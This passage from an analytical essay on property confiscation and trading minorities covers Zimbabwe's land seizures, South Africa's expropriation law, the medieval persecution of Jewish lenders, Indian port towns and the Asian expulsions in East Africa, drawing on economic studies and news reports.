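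La Nouvelle Tribune's *67 fermes rendues à des Européens pour obtenir un allègement de dette* (2026) puts the total number of confiscated farms at more than 5,400. About a dozen white farmers died in the violence. Senior officials and army officers got many of the best farms, but roughly 150,000 ordinary families received small plots. Hundreds of thousands of black farm workers and their relatives lost their livelihoods, and often their homes. These workers had done most of the work on the white farms but had no title to the land and no claim to compensation.

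### What the seizures cost

The tobacco crop, Zimbabwe's main farm export, fell from about 237 million kilograms in 2000 to less than 50 million in 2008. Banks could no longer lend against farms, because the old title deeds had become worthless and the new occupiers had none. The economy shrank by more than a third. Sofokleous10's *Η Ζιμπάμπουε επιστρέφει στους Ευρωπαίους ιδιοκτήτες αγροκτήματα που είχαν κατασχεθεί* (2026) reports that the farm seizures hastened the currency's collapse in 2008 and left the country struggling to feed itself.

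Droughts, a costly war in Congo and the government's habit of printing money to pay its bills also contributed. By 2018 the tobacco crop had passed its old record, with small black farmers growing most of it. So the country could eventually replace the white farmers, but the transition was ruinous.

Zimbabwe's experience supports Assadi's claim that confiscation can hurt far more people than those whose property is taken. Nobody in Zimbabwe could tell which property would be safe, whereas owners in East Asia could. The damage to the economy did not deter Mugabe, who thought he might otherwise lose office, and he stayed in power until 2017.

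### The compensation deed

In 2020 Mugabe's successor, Emmerson Mnangagwa, agreed to pay about 4,000 former farmers $3.5 billion for buildings, irrigation and other improvements, but nothing for the land. His government said Britain should pay for the land because colonists had taken it. The farmers were supposed to receive half the money within a year and the rest within five, but the state could not raise it.

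Zimbabwe later offered farmers 1 per cent of their claims in cash and 99 per cent in dollar bonds, which mature in two to ten years and pay 2 per cent interest, according to The Zimbabwe Mail's *Zimbabwe allocates further US$30 million*. A farmer with a claim of $1 million gets $10,000 in cash and $990,000 in bonds. If all his bonds ran for ten years, he could sell them for about $500,000 if investors wanted an annual return of 10 per cent, or about $240,000 if they wanted 20 per cent. Zimbabwe has defaulted on billions of dollars of foreign debt, so investors may want a return closer to 20 per cent.

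By October 2026 the government said it had paid $508 million, of which only $12.6 million was cash. The Zimbabwean's *White Zimbabwean Farmers Reportedly Return 25 Years After Mugabe Seizures* (2026) takes these figures from Bloomberg. The cash is less than half of 1 per cent of the whole settlement, or about $3,150 for each of the 4,000 farmers. The Zimbabwe Mail puts the claims already settled at $724 million, with $7.2 million in cash. The totals are hard to reconcile, but both include the bonds at face value. In New Zimbabwe's *Zimbabwe’s payments to former white farmers reach $508million* (2026), the deputy finance minister says farmers were paid once they had accepted the bonds.

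Foreign owners have done much better because their governments had signed investment treaties with Zimbabwe. The state owes them for land as well as improvements. allAfrica's *Zimbabwe Pays U.S.$40m in Compensation to BIPPA-Protected Former White Farmers* (2026) reports that the state has paid $40 million on 93 such farms, about 31 per cent of the $130.5 million due. In May 2026 the agriculture minister told parliament that the state was returning 67 farms to Danish, Swiss, German and Dutch citizens.

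Zimbabwe owed foreign creditors $13.6 billion in September 2025, including $7.7 billion in arrears, and the creditors want it to settle the farm disputes before they grant debt relief. The treaties Zimbabwe had signed with other governments did not stop the farm seizures, but they became useful once it needed debt relief from those governments.

Some white farmers have returned without recovering their property. The Zimbabwean reports that about 400 work in joint ventures with black landholders, and that another 400 kept farming after giving up part of their land. The new landholders want the white farmers' skills and equipment, but the farmers now depend on leases. Zimbabwe's 2022 census counted about 25,000 white residents, perhaps a tenth of the number at independence.

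### South Africa's property clause

South Africa's 1913 land law confined the black majority to about 7 per cent of the country, later raised to about 13. Under apartheid the state forced some 3.5 million people from their homes. The white minority still controlled the army and most of the economy when it negotiated with the African National Congress (ANC) in the early 1990s, so neither side could impose its terms.

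Their compromise became section 25 of the 1996 constitution, reproduced in LawLibrary's *Expropriation Act, 2024* (2024). The state may expropriate property for a public purpose or in the public interest, which explicitly includes land reform. Compensation must be "just and equitable", and market value is only one factor a court must consider, along with others such as how the owner acquired the land and how much the state had subsidised it. People who lost land under racist laws after 19 June 1913 are entitled to restitution or other redress, but most of the conquest happened before that date.

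The clause therefore protects present owners while recognising that the old state had not respected property rights. In a passage Maseko quotes in *Property*, the Constitutional Court reasoned that this past disregard made it more important to respect property rights now, but that the people who had been denied those rights also needed secure property. The anti-apartheid leader Steve Biko had suggested, according to *Justice in just and equitable compensation*, that whites might have to give the land back for whatever price the new government thought it was worth.

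South Africa redistributed land slowly. The government planned to transfer 30 per cent of white-owned farmland by 1999 but repeatedly postponed the deadline. By the late 2010s, its programmes had transferred about a tenth, although estimates that include private purchases and land the state kept for itself come closer to a quarter. A government audit in 2017 found that whites, then about 8 per cent of the population, owned 72 per cent of the farmland held by individuals. Companies and trusts held much of the other farmland.

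*Constitution's mandate for transformation* argues that the property clause, which critics often blame for this, gives the state a strong mandate for reform that the state has left undeveloped. The record supports this argument. Ngcukaitobi (2025), in *Expropriation Act*, says that research has found no expropriations for land reform since 1994, even though the state had the power throughout. Governments mostly bought from willing sellers and spent less than 1 per cent of the national budget on land reform.

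### The Expropriation Act

A new South African law would make it clearer when the state can expropriate land without paying for it. President Cyril Ramaphosa signed it in December 2024 (on the 20th according to CMS's *The Expropriation Act 13 of 2024* (2025), or the 22nd according to Ngcukaitobi), and his government published it in January 2025. Section 12(3) lists cases in which zero compensation may be just and equitable, such as when an owner has abandoned the land or holds it only to profit from rising prices. The section does not give the state an automatic right to take land without paying, and an owner can still ask a court to set the compensation.

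President Donald Trump claimed that the law aimed to seize Afrikaners' farms, but nobody has yet lost a farm under it. It takes effect only when Ramaphosa proclaims a starting date, and Moonstone's *SCA’s property rights ruling has lessons for new expropriation law* confirms that he had not done so more than a year after signing it. Until he does, a 1975 expropriation law applies.

The courts have been enforcing limits under that older law. A company had won an eviction order against hundreds of people who had settled on its land near Bronkhorstspruit. The city of Tshwane, which had to find them other housing before the eviction, tried to expropriate the land instead. On 29 May 2026 the Supreme Court of Appeal ruled against the city because the city had not identified a law that allowed the expropriation and was in substance trying to avoid the eviction order.

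The new act is also being challenged in court, and three judges in Cape Town heard five days of argument in August 2026 (Hawker 2026, in *Unpacked*). The challengers include the Democratic Alliance, a member of Ramaphosa's own coalition, and AfriForum, an Afrikaner lobby group. AfriForum's chief executive warned that confiscation in Zimbabwe enriched the political elite and impoverished everyone else (The Citizen's *High Court showdown*, 2026). The president's lawyers replied that the constitution already lets judges set compensation at zero when the circumstances justify it (Briefly News' *Ramaphosa's Legal Team Defends Expropriation Act in Western Cape High Court*). News reports up to October mention no ruling.

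### Legal guarantees and rulers' interests

Legal guarantees constrained some governments. The Lancaster House limits made land reform slower and more expensive in the 1980s, and may have given white farmers a decade to earn money and plan. But the limits were probably not the main restraint on Mugabe. They expired in 1990, and the mass seizures came ten years later, when he faced losing an election and needed land to reward supporters more than he needed the farmers' exports. This fits Albertus's account of why rulers turn on landowners.

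Kenya's leaders had less reason to break their bargain because foreign money paid for the settlers' farms, African buyers repaid much of it, and politicians could obtain farms without frightening investors. Britain offered nothing for most of Kenya's Asian traders, and nobody knows whether Kenyatta would have respected white property if it had offered nothing for the settlers either.

South Africa is the best evidence that a constitution can protect a minority's property, since its government still loses property cases and generally obeys the courts. But the constitution alone cannot explain the ANC's restraint. Changing the property clause takes two thirds of the National Assembly and the support of six of the nine provinces. Between 2004 and 2009 the ANC held almost 70 per cent of the seats and led most provincial governments, but it did not change the clause. It depended on taxes and investment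 from the existing economy, and it could reward supporters with government jobs, contracts and company shares instead of farms. When it did try to amend the clause in 2021, it no longer had two thirds of the seats. The amendment failed because the Democratic Alliance, which thought it went too far, and the radical Economic Freedom Fighters, who wanted it to go further, both voted against it.

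## Whether economic usefulness protected Jews and other trading minorities

Trading minorities usually owned little land, unlike white settlers in Africa, whose farms a government could take and give to somebody else. They lent money, bought up crops and knew merchants in distant ports, so driving them out could leave the majority without credit or customers. This usefulness did not reliably protect them. English, French and Spanish rulers expelled their Jewish subjects, and mobs in the Russian Empire attacked Jews in three major waves between 1881 and the early 1920s.

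### Why trade might provoke hostility

Hubert Blalock thought middleman minorities were fairly safe in good times and exposed in bad ones. A ruler welcomes such a group because it is useful and too weak to threaten him. When a crisis turns the public against the ruler, he can give up the minority at little risk to himself.

Bonacich put more weight on conflicts in the marketplace. Customers want lower prices and cheaper loans. Rival shopkeepers cannot compete with family businesses whose members work long hours for little pay, and workers fear that this cheap labour will push down their own wages. Because members of the minority lend to and hire one another, ordinary competition rarely drives them out, so their opponents resort to discriminatory laws, expulsion or violence.

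Chua's theory concerns countries that introduce free markets and elections together. Markets make the minority richer, elections give power to the poor majority, and politicians win votes by attacking the minority. She expects one of three reactions: confiscation, a ruler who abandons democracy and allies himself with the minority, or violence against the minority itself. Jha quotes her claim that this happens "in highly predictable ways". Her theory can't explain all such violence, since medieval kings persecuted Jews without elections. Jha also gives contrary evidence from India, where riots between Hindus and Muslims were rarer when more parties competed seriously for power in a state, probably because the parties needed Muslim votes.

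Critics object that these theories can shift blame to the victims, because they explain violence by what the victims did for a living. Bonacich's theory is especially open to this objection because she treats a minority's close ties and portable trades as causes of hostility, when they may be results of it. Laws and guild rules kept Jews out of farming and most crafts in much of medieval Europe, and people whom a king might expel at any time had good reason to keep their wealth portable. Most Jews were not rich lenders. *Middleman Minorities and Ethnic Violence* (Grosfeld, Sakalli and Zhuravskaya, 2020) describes the Jews of the Russian Empire as a poor minority who suffered double taxation and restrictions on where they could live.

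Hatred could also outlast any economic reason for it. *Jewish Persecutions and Weather Shocks*, by Anderson, Johnson and Koyama, cites research that traced local antisemitism in Germany from the massacres of the Black Death to the violence of the 1920s. An economic theory may help explain when and where attacks happened, but it is less able to explain why the attackers chose Jews.

### Muslim traders in Indian ports

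Jha gives three conditions for lasting tolerance: the minority supplies something that locals cannot supply themselves, locals cannot copy or seize the source of what it supplies, and there is a peaceful way of sharing the profits. The third matters because a few traders who control the only route to a distant market can charge high prices and grow rich. In a bad year, desperate locals may care more about the traders' savings than about next year's trade. The podcast Rocking Our Priors, which interviewed Jha, lists a different third condition, that the weaker group can credibly threaten to leave or stop work. Both ideas appear in his model.

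Jha thinks Muslim merchants in India's medieval ports met all the conditions. They dominated shipping to the Middle East until the seventeenth century, partly because the pilgrimage to Mecca was also an enormous textile market that only Muslims could enter. Hindus could not seize this network or build a rival one. Any Muslim could join a pilgrimage and trade along the way, so competition among Muslims kept their prices down and let Hindus share the gains. A Muslim cleric writing about the Malabar coast in 1528 found it remarkable that Hindu chiefs did not oppress Muslims, who were less than a tenth of the population.

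European shipping ended this dominance by about 1700. Jha used records of Hindu-Muslim riots from 1850 to 1950 to examine whether the old ports were still unusually peaceful.

| | Towns | Share with any riot | Average number of riots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medieval ports | 59 | 10% | 0.14 |
| Natural harbours that were not medieval ports | 53 | 17% | 0.93 |
| All towns that were not medieval ports | 476 | 42% | 1.12 |

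He then compared 248 towns with complete records, adjusting for geography and medieval history. The ports had about a fifth as many riots as similar towns and were around 25 percentage points less likely to have had any. Between 1950 and 1995, they still had about half as many riots as similar towns.

Merchants might have settled where people were already tolerant. To rule this out, Jha looked at towns that became ports because the medieval coastline gave them a natural harbour. These estimates also suggest that ports were more peaceful, but most estimates of the effect on whether a town had any riot are too imprecise to rule out no effect. Better evidence comes from 13 ports that silted up and lost their shipping. They stayed about as peaceful as the other ports, so continuing trade does not explain the difference. Towns on inland trade routes were no more peaceful than average. Hindus there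 could copy Muslim traders by carrying goods overland in short stages.

Surat and Ahmadabad, less than 140 miles apart, suggest how peace between Hindus and Muslims could outlast the trade that produced it. Surat was a port where the Bohras, a community of Muslim merchants, became prominent. They kept to businesses that many Hindus avoided, such as hardware, and paid for clinics that also treated their neighbours. Ahmadabad grew around a Muslim court, where Hindu and Muslim craftsmen competed for the same patrons. The two cities have similar proportions of Muslims, but the riots of 2002 killed more than 324 people in Ahmadabad and did much less damage in Surat.

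Jha's study measures riots, so it says little about taxes or confiscation. A ruler could have squeezed the merchants of a perfectly calm port.

### How English kings used Jewish lenders

Jewish lenders in medieval Europe met the first of Jha's conditions but not the second. The Church forbade Christians to lend at interest, so borrowers needed Jewish lenders. But anyone with money and a way around the ban could copy the business. Loans were also easy to seize, because whoever controlled the courts that enforced them could cancel the debts or collect the money himself.

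Rulers at first competed to attract Jews. The Bishop of Speyer wrote in 1084 that bringing them in would increase his town's glory a thousandfold. Under the bargain that developed, as Anderson and colleagues describe it, Jews became "serfs of the exchequer", whom the king protected from violence and could tax as he pleased. People at the time compared them to sponges, because they soaked up money from borrowers through interest and the king then squeezed it out of them.

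England developed this arrangement furthest. Jews settled there after the Norman Conquest of 1066. Royal officers protected them, and royal courts enforced their loans. When a lender died, the king usually took part of the estate and sometimes all of it. When Aaron of Lincoln, perhaps the richest man in England, died in 1186, about 430 people owed him some £15,000, and the crown set up a special office to collect it. A knight who had borrowed from a Jewish lender could end up owing the king. Landowners resented this enough to put limits on such debts into Magna Carta in 1215.

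In 1190 a mob besieged the Jews of York in the royal castle, where about 150 died. The attackers then went to York Minster and burned the records of their debts. From 1194 the crown required officials to keep copies of loans in locked chests, and a new department, the Exchequer of the Jewry, supervised the business. The copies made it pointless to kill a lender in order to destroy his records. The king could also use them to see how much each lender could pay.

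Henry III used this knowledge to impose enormous special taxes on the Jews, demanding 20,000 marks in 1241 and 60,000 marks (£40,000) in 1244. Suppose a lender is owed £100 and must pay £40 in tax within weeks. Few of his borrowers can repay early, so he sells £80 of his loans to a courtier at half price. The king gets his £40, and the lender is left with £20 in loans. The courtier can now demand the full £80 and take the land of borrowers who cannot pay. The taxes therefore ruined the lenders and made borrowers hate them more. In 1255 Henry, short of money again, mortgaged his rights over the Jews to his brother.

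Rebel barons attacked Jewish communities in the 1260s, and their leader, Simon de Montfort, cancelled debts owed to Jews. By the time Edward I became king in 1272, the communities had little left to tax. Edward could also borrow from Italian bankers, and in 1275 he gained a permanent customs duty on wool exports, which helped him repay them. The same year he banned Jews from lending at interest. He allowed them to trade, practise crafts and rent farmland, but guilds and hostile neighbours made this difficult. In 1278 and 1279 his officials arrested hundreds of Jews for clipping silver from coins and executed well over 200 of them.

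Edward expelled the remaining two or three thousand Jews in 1290, partly in return for Parliament's agreement to a general tax. The tax raised about £116,000, almost three times Henry's largest demand on the Jews. Edward also took their houses and claimed what borrowers still owed them.

Edward expelled the Jews after he had exhausted their wealth and found other sources of credit, which fits the view that usefulness protects people until someone can replace them. But money was not his only motive. Three years earlier he had expelled the Jews of Gascony, his duchy in south-western France, without receiving a grant from Parliament in return. The Church had pressed rulers for decades to separate Jews from Christians, and accusations that Jews murdered Christian children had been spreading since the twelfth century.

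### Recalls in France and cancelled debts in Germany

French kings repeatedly expelled the Jews and readmitted them when it suited the crown. Philip Augustus expelled them from the royal lands in 1182 and released their borrowers from their debts on condition that they paid the crown a fifth of what they owed. He readmitted the Jews in 1198 and taxed their lending. Philip IV expelled them again in 1306, seized their property and had his officials collect their loans. His son Louis X readmitted them in 1315 for a term of twelve years. They could pursue their old debtors, but the king took two thirds of what they recovered.

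The recalls are good evidence that kings found Jewish lenders useful, but they also show that this usefulness gave the lenders little protection. A king who could expel the Jews, collect the debts owed to them and later charge them to return might profit more than one who left them in peace.

Most of the Jews who returned after the recall of 1315 had left again within a few years. Harvests failed across northern Europe between 1315 and 1321, and in 1320 a popular movement called the Shepherds' Crusade attacked royal castles and then massacred Jews in the south. Anderson and colleagues note that the king protected Jews where he could, and that the killing took place where his authority was weak. People at the time reported that debtors had encouraged the attackers. Another recall in 1359 helped to pay the ransom of King John, whom the English had captured. Charles VI ordered the last general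 expulsion from medieval France in 1394.

In the German lands, emperors claimed the same rights over Jews as other kings but often pawned those rights to princes and cities. Several authorities could therefore tax the same community, but none could reliably protect it. In February 1349, before the plague had reached Strasbourg, the guilds there overthrew a town council that had defended the Jews against charges of poisoning wells. The new council burned hundreds of Jews, cancelled the debts owed to them and divided their cash among the craftsmen.

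In 1385 King Wenceslas used a less violent method of taking the loans, letting a league of Swabian cities take over those of local Jews in return for 40,000 gulden. Many borrowers had a quarter of their debt cancelled and owed the rest to the city. The king, the cities and these borrowers all gained at the lenders' expense. A wider cancellation followed in 1390. Many German cities expelled their Jews in the next century, including Cologne in 1424.

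### Cold summers and weak rulers

Anderson and colleagues tested whether economic trouble made persecution of Jews more likely. They used an encyclopedia of Jewish history to identify 1,366 persecutions, including 821 expulsions, in 936 European cities between 1100 and 1800. They matched these with past temperatures estimated from tree rings, ice cores and old documents. Cold summers are a useful test because they damaged grain crops and Jews could not have caused them.

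A city with a Jewish community had roughly a 2 per cent chance of a persecution in any five-year period. If the previous five growing seasons had been about a third of a degree colder than usual, the chance rose to about 3 per cent. Excluding the expulsions from Spain in 1492 and Portugal in 1497 halves the effect. The effect was stronger where the soil was poor and the state was weak. Anderson and colleagues suggest that weak rulers could not suppress unrest and were also more tempted to rob Jews when other revenue fell. In a VoxEU column on an earlier version of the study, they reported that the weather had no discernible effect on expulsions after 1600.

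This result supports Blalock's theory that the danger comes in a crisis. But the two best-known national expulsions fit poorly with the idea that strong states protect minorities. England expelled its Jews in 1290, when it had one of the most effective governments in Europe, and Spain did so in 1492, when its monarchy was growing stronger. A king too weak to stop a massacre could hardly have removed all the Jews from a country within a few months. A strong state probably reduces mob violence but makes the ruler's own decision more important.

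Jha explains the fate of Spain's Jews partly by the crown's ability to replace them. Many Jews had converted to Christianity, some under threat, and these converts could supply the administrative skills that the crown had once needed from Jews. In Italian cities, Jewish lenders faced competition from charitable Christian pawnshops, which began lending to the poor in the fifteenth century. Anderson and colleagues add that poor borrowers in Italy often defended Jewish lenders while city elites opposed them, so one part of the majority could need a minority when another part did not.

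### The Black Death and the Reformation

Economists have used two large upheavals to test whether people spared Jews whom they needed. *Negative Shocks and Mass Persecutions* (Jedwab, Johnson and Koyama, 2017) compares plague deaths and attacks on Jews city by city during the Black Death of 1347 to 1352. The plague made persecution more likely overall, as frightened people blamed Jews for it. But cities with higher death rates were less likely to persecute. Jedwab and colleagues argue that the survivors there had more need of the remaining traders and lenders. Grosfeld and colleagues summarise the research similarly, saying that towns where Jews provided these services escaped the violence.

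A high death rate could also have prevented violence by leaving fewer people able to organise it. Massacres that took place before the plague arrived, as in Strasbourg, cannot have been a response to local deaths. Even so, the finding is hard to reconcile with the idea that more suffering always leads to more scapegoating.

After the Reformation began in 1517, Catholics were still banned from charging interest, while Protestants increasingly ignored the ban and became lenders. *Religion, Division of Labor, and Conflict* (Becker and Pascali, 2019) compares Protestant and Catholic areas of Germany before and after the Reformation, using data from more than 1,000 cities over 600 years. Persecutions and anti-Jewish publications became more common in Protestant areas relative to Catholic ones.

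The change was greater in Protestant cities where Jews had already established themselves as moneylenders. Martin Luther's writings against the Jews might explain a change, since in 1543 he urged rulers to burn synagogues and take Jewish property, but his sermons should have affected other Protestant cities too. Christians who had begun lending may have wanted to get rid of their Jewish competitors, although old resentment among borrowers could have had the same effect.

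### Debts and pogroms in the Russian Empire

In the Pale of Settlement, the western region where the Russian Empire confined most of its Jews, economic usefulness seems to have made violence against them more likely. In 1897 Jews were about 11 per cent of the Pale's population but 92 per cent of its grain traders and 37 per cent of its moneylenders. Peasants needed both services and had few non-Jewish grain traders to turn to.

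Grosfeld and colleagues divided the Pale into 576 squares and recorded whether each had a pogrom, a mob attack on Jews, in every year from 1800 to 1927. The average chance was 0.5 per cent a year. Crop failures alone did not raise it, but crop failures that coincided with political turmoil did, such as the assassination of Tsar Alexander II in 1881 or the revolutions of 1905 and 1917. The famine of 1891, the worst in the empire's history up to then, did not set off a wave of pogroms because the country was politically calm.

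When the local crop failed and grain prices were high during a period of turmoil, the chance of a pogrom depended on what local Jews did for a living. It was close to zero in places with no Jewish moneylenders and few Jewish grain traders, and 12.5 per cent where Jews held all the jobs in moneylending and grain trading. Places where Jews dominated trade in other goods had no such increase.

Grosfeld and colleagues explain this by how lenders treated bad debts. Suppose a peasant cannot repay 10 roubles after a failed harvest. The lender can seize the peasant's cow, worth 4 roubles, and lose him as a customer, or wait and earn 2 roubles a year from him. The lender values next year's money at 90 per cent of this year's. If their relationship has a 95 per cent chance of surviving each year, waiting is worth about 11.8 roubles. If a revolution cuts that chance to 50 per cent, waiting is worth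 only about 1.6 roubles, so the lender does better to take the cow. Peasants who expected such demands might attack first. In 1881 many feared that the new tsar would bring back serfdom, which would have made any promise to repay nearly worthless.

The debt explanation fits the timing of the violence well, but the data do not identify the attackers, so they cannot show that debtors led the pogroms. The occupational figures come from the 1897 census, taken after the first great wave, and may partly reflect its effects. Grosfeld and colleagues reject the idea that mobs simply used Jews as scapegoats, since that would not explain why occupation mattered. But hungry people might still have blamed grain traders in particular for the price of bread, even if they owed those traders nothing. The debt explanation also does not fit the last wave very well, because soldiers carried out many of those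 massacres, including the one at Proskurov in 1919, which killed as many as 1,700 people.

### When usefulness helped

In most of these studies, Jews or Muslims were safer where the majority needed them and could not easily replace them. This protection weakened when Christians took up lending or a king found other bankers, and it could fail suddenly when public order broke down. Lending was especially dangerous, because borrowers need a lender before the loan but may gain from his disappearance afterwards. Hindu weavers who sold cloth through Muslim merchants had no similar reason to want those merchants gone.

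The studies differ on whether competition increases persecution. Becker and Pascali attribute the rise in persecution to rivalry between Jewish and Christian lenders, but in the Pale the violence was worst where Jews had the fewest rivals. Both findings could be right, since a monopoly removes jealous competitors but leaves all angry debtors owing money to the same minority. Jha's third condition does not resolve the disagreement. Jewish grain traders in the Pale were numerous and mostly far from rich, which suggests that they competed with one another, yet mobs still attacked them.

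The findings on crises also differ. Cold summers made persecution more likely, but higher plague mortality made it less likely. A plausible reason is that a bad harvest makes borrowers poorer without much reducing their number, while a plague makes skilled survivors scarce. Political collapse was disastrous for Jews in the Pale, yet many Indian ports stayed relatively peaceful through the partition of 1947. Jha found that the ports' advantage was greatest where politicians had little reason to protect Muslims. Surat's merchants had spent centuries building charities and business associations that could calm a crisis without the state's help. Jewish lenders in the Pale and medieval England seem to have had less such support from their neighbours.

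Power explains the sharpest reversals better than usefulness does. English and French kings protected, robbed and expelled the same communities of Jewish lenders, though ordinary borrowers needed credit throughout. A minority's value to its neighbours could not protect it from an outside conqueror either. The Ottoman port of Salonica welcomed Jewish refugees from Spain, whose trading links to western Europe made them valuable. Jha writes that for four centuries the city had a reputation as the most tolerant place for Jews in Europe. It became part of Greece in 1912. German forces occupied it in 1941 and two years later deported more than 40,000 of its Jews, nearly the whole community, to Auschwitz.

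## Asians in East Africa and Chinese in Southeast Asia

When colonial rule ended in East Africa and most of Southeast Asia, Indian or Chinese families ran much of the trade. The new states could not quickly replace their shops, mills and transport firms. Some governments expelled these minorities and others restricted them, while Thailand, which had never been a colony, largely absorbed its Chinese population. All of these minorities were useful, so usefulness alone can't explain why they were treated differently. The table lists other facts that might explain it, with approximate figures.

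| | Share of population | Citizenship | Protector | Chances of exit | Cost of expulsion to the rulers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uganda, 1972 | Under 1% | A third were citizens | Britain, reluctantly | Poor until Britain had to open its doors | Heavy for the country, light for the army |
| Kenya, 1967 | 1–2% | Many had only British passports | Britain, then African business partners | Slow, under a British quota | Lost trade, skills and investment |
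| Tanzania, 1971 | Under 1% | Half were citizens | President Nyerere | Slow, under the same quota | Lost skills that state firms needed |
| Malaysia, 1969 | A third | Most were citizens | Their own votes and parties | Good for the educated | Economic ruin and perhaps civil war |
| Indonesia, 1998 | 2–3% | Nearly all were citizens | Suharto | Good for the rich | Lost capital and distribution networks |
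| Thailand, 1930s–50s | A tenth | Those born there were citizens | Officials with shares in their firms | Return to China, until 1949 | Lost most urban trade |
| Vietnam, 1978 | 3% | Most southerners were citizens | China, by then an enemy | By land to China, or by sea for gold | Lost miners, dockers and traders |

### How Asians came to run Uganda's trade

Britain brought more than 30,000 Indian labourers to East Africa from the 1890s to build a railway inland. Only a quarter of them settled there, according to *The new position of East Africa's Asians* (Tandon and Raphael, 1984). Many of the later immigrants were small traders, mostly from Gujarat in western India. Colonial law then helped divide the economy by race. Africans in Uganda could not own cotton gins, and special rules discouraged banks from lending to them. A 1938 ordinance restricted Asian trade in the countryside, supposedly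 to protect Africans from competition, but it strengthened the Asians' hold on the towns.

A few Asian families became very rich. The Mehtas and Madhvanis bought rubber plantations at auction when prices crashed after the First World War, and planted sugar instead (Mamdani, 2022, in *The Asian Question*). African businessmen wanted a larger share of trade, and in 1959 one of them led a boycott of Asian shops. Over the next seven months, African traders took over small trading centres and transport services, but about 10,000 African workers lost their jobs.

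When Uganda became independent in 1962, Asians who were not automatically citizens had two years to apply for citizenship. Many waited until the last few months, which African leaders took as a sign of disloyalty, and the government later stopped processing some 12,000 applications. President Milton Obote's trade licensing and immigration laws of 1969 and 1970 made it hard for non-citizens to work. Britain had already restricted the entry of its own passport holders in 1968, unless they had a parent or grandparent born in Britain or another close connection.

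Thousands of people could therefore neither earn a living in Uganda nor leave for Britain. Mamdani, whom Idi Amin expelled along with the others, estimates that at least 12,000 were living in temples, mosques and crowded single rooms. In his account, they celebrated the expulsion because it forced Britain to let them in. The richer families, he explains, had a political ally in Obote, a northerner who needed Asian merchants as a counterweight to the landed elite of Buganda, the old kingdom around the capital. When Amin overthrew Obote in 1971, he looked for support to that elite, which was happy to see the Asians go.

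### Amin's ninety days

On 4 August 1972 Amin gave Uganda's Asians ninety days to leave. He changed his mind several times about whether the order covered citizens, but soldiers frightened most Asian citizens into leaving too. Officials took Ugandan papers from an estimated 15,000 people, often because they couldn't produce a birth or marriage certificate. Each emigrant could take about £55 in cash. Mamdani says there was no large-scale loss of life, although soldiers robbed and raped some people as they left.

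Estimates of the number expelled range from about 50,000 to 80,000. The 1969 census counted 74,308 Asians, but many left over the next three years, so Tandon and Raphael's figure of around 50,000 is plausible. Britain admitted more than 27,000 of those expelled, India about 10,000 and Canada about 6,000.

Britain was a weak protector of Uganda's British Asians because it did not want them. It sent a minister to ask Amin for more time, but he refused to extend the deadline. *The British government, Idi Amin and the expulsion of British Asians* also describes covert schemes to change his mind. Most African governments did not publicly object to the expulsion. According to a 2022 talk at the University of Oxford, the Organisation of African Unity accepted that Asians did not belong in Africa.

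Amin's government redistributed 5,655 firms, farms and estates, about one for every 1,800 of Uganda's roughly ten million people. Nearly all went to individuals, with soldiers and officials among the main beneficiaries. Political scientist Meghan Garrity, writing in Good Authority (2022), notes that the expulsion was very popular although it left peasants and urban workers as poor as before. According to Daily Monitor's *Aftermath of the Asian expulsion on Uganda’s economy*, Amin decreed that owners would receive compensation. In practice, most had their property confiscated, and former owners were still pursuing their claims in 1984.

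Many of the new owners had never run a business, and Amin made their work harder. For months he toured Kampala's shops two or three times a week and told the owners how to run them (The Independent). Manufacturing output fell by about two thirds between 1972 and 1979. The sugar industry, which the Mehtas and Madhvanis had built, had almost collapsed by the early 1980s.

The loss of the Asians was only one cause of Uganda's economic decline. *Disciplining Citizens and Commodities* also blames misrule and the turbulent world economy of the 1970s, and Daily Monitor's *Asian expulsion plunges economy into a tailspin* argues that Uganda would have faced a debt crisis even if the Asians had stayed. The Economist's *From Kampala to the Cabinet Room* says Asians had accounted for about 90 per cent of tax revenue. That seems too high for a group with about a fifth of national income, unless it includes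 customs duties and sales taxes that Asian firms passed on to African customers. The damage was still clearly large, but Amin survived it. Tanzania's army drove him out in 1979 after he invaded Tanzania.

### Getting the property back

A 1982 act cancelled the transfers of Asian property and let former owners apply to recover it, according to Land Portal. By May 1984 Uganda had received 1,696 applications (Hansard, 1984), while a state board was managing 9,000 to 10,000 properties, according to Watchdog Uganda. The Madhvani and Mehta groups returned as companies, but few families wanted to live in Uganda during a civil war.

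Yoweri Museveni, who took power in 1986, wanted foreign investment and invited the Asians back. Mamdani writes that several hundred owners of large properties returned in the 1990s to claim them. Few small owners did, perhaps because a shop in a provincial town was not worth the trouble of reclaiming from someone who had occupied it for twenty years. Unscrupulous lawyers sought out these small owners in Britain and Canada, hoping to get control of their property.

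The process is still unfinished. In 2026 the board's head admitted to members of parliament that it had no complete list of its properties (The Independent's *COSASE demands full asset register from departed Asians property board* (2026)). Daily Monitor's *Asian properties* reports that the board was checking claims to 20,600 properties, about twice as many as it was supposed to have had in 1983. Watchdog Uganda's *COSASE Grills Finance Minister-Led Departed Asians Property Board Over Missing Asset Register* (2026) says rent arrears stood at 2.83 billion shillings (about $750,000) in 2023, and that the defence ministry owed a third of this.

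Some returnees have done extremely well. Sudhir Ruparelia left as a teenager in 1972, came back in 1985 with about $25,000, founded a bank and became one of Kampala's biggest landlords. He lost the bank when regulators took it over, and he and other former shareholders are now claiming at least €200 million in London (Eagle Online's *Sudhir Ruparelia* (2026)). The dispute is about banking rather than ethnicity, but it is an example of rich returnees still turning to courts abroad.

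Uganda now has about 27,000 Asians. Under the 1995 constitution, only members of listed indigenous groups are citizens by birth, so even Asians whose families have lived there for generations do not qualify. Mamdani says Museveni treats Asians as "investors", who get business privileges but no secure place in the country. This may change, as the speaker of parliament said in 2026 that he looked forward to recognising them as an indigenous group (New African's *Will Asians become Uganda’s 57th tribe?*).

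### Slower methods in Kenya and Tanzania

Kenya also tried to transfer Asian businesses to Africans, but it did so gradually. Under laws passed in 1967, non-citizens needed temporary work permits and could trade only in certain areas and goods. These restrictions hurt small shopkeepers and clerks first. Large Asian firms found African partners, including ministers and senior officials, who shared the profits and protected them.

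Many Kenyan Asians planned to leave for Britain eventually, but rumours that it would shut them out caused a rush. About 13,600 Asians moved from East Africa to Britain in 1967 and another 12,800 in the first two months of 1968, more than five times the 1967 monthly rate. Britain then set a quota of 1,500 families a year. Kenya's Asian population fell from 176,613 in 1962 to 139,037 in 1969, and to perhaps 105,000 by 1973.

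Getting money out was harder. An emigrant could legally take £2,500 and then £1,000 a year, so a family with £50,000 would have needed almost 50 years to move it all. Some importers used false invoices to get around the limit. If an importer paid £12,000 for goods worth £10,000, the supplier could put the extra £2,000 into the importer's London account. Insecurity encouraged such tricks, and politicians then cited them as proof that Asians were robbing the country.

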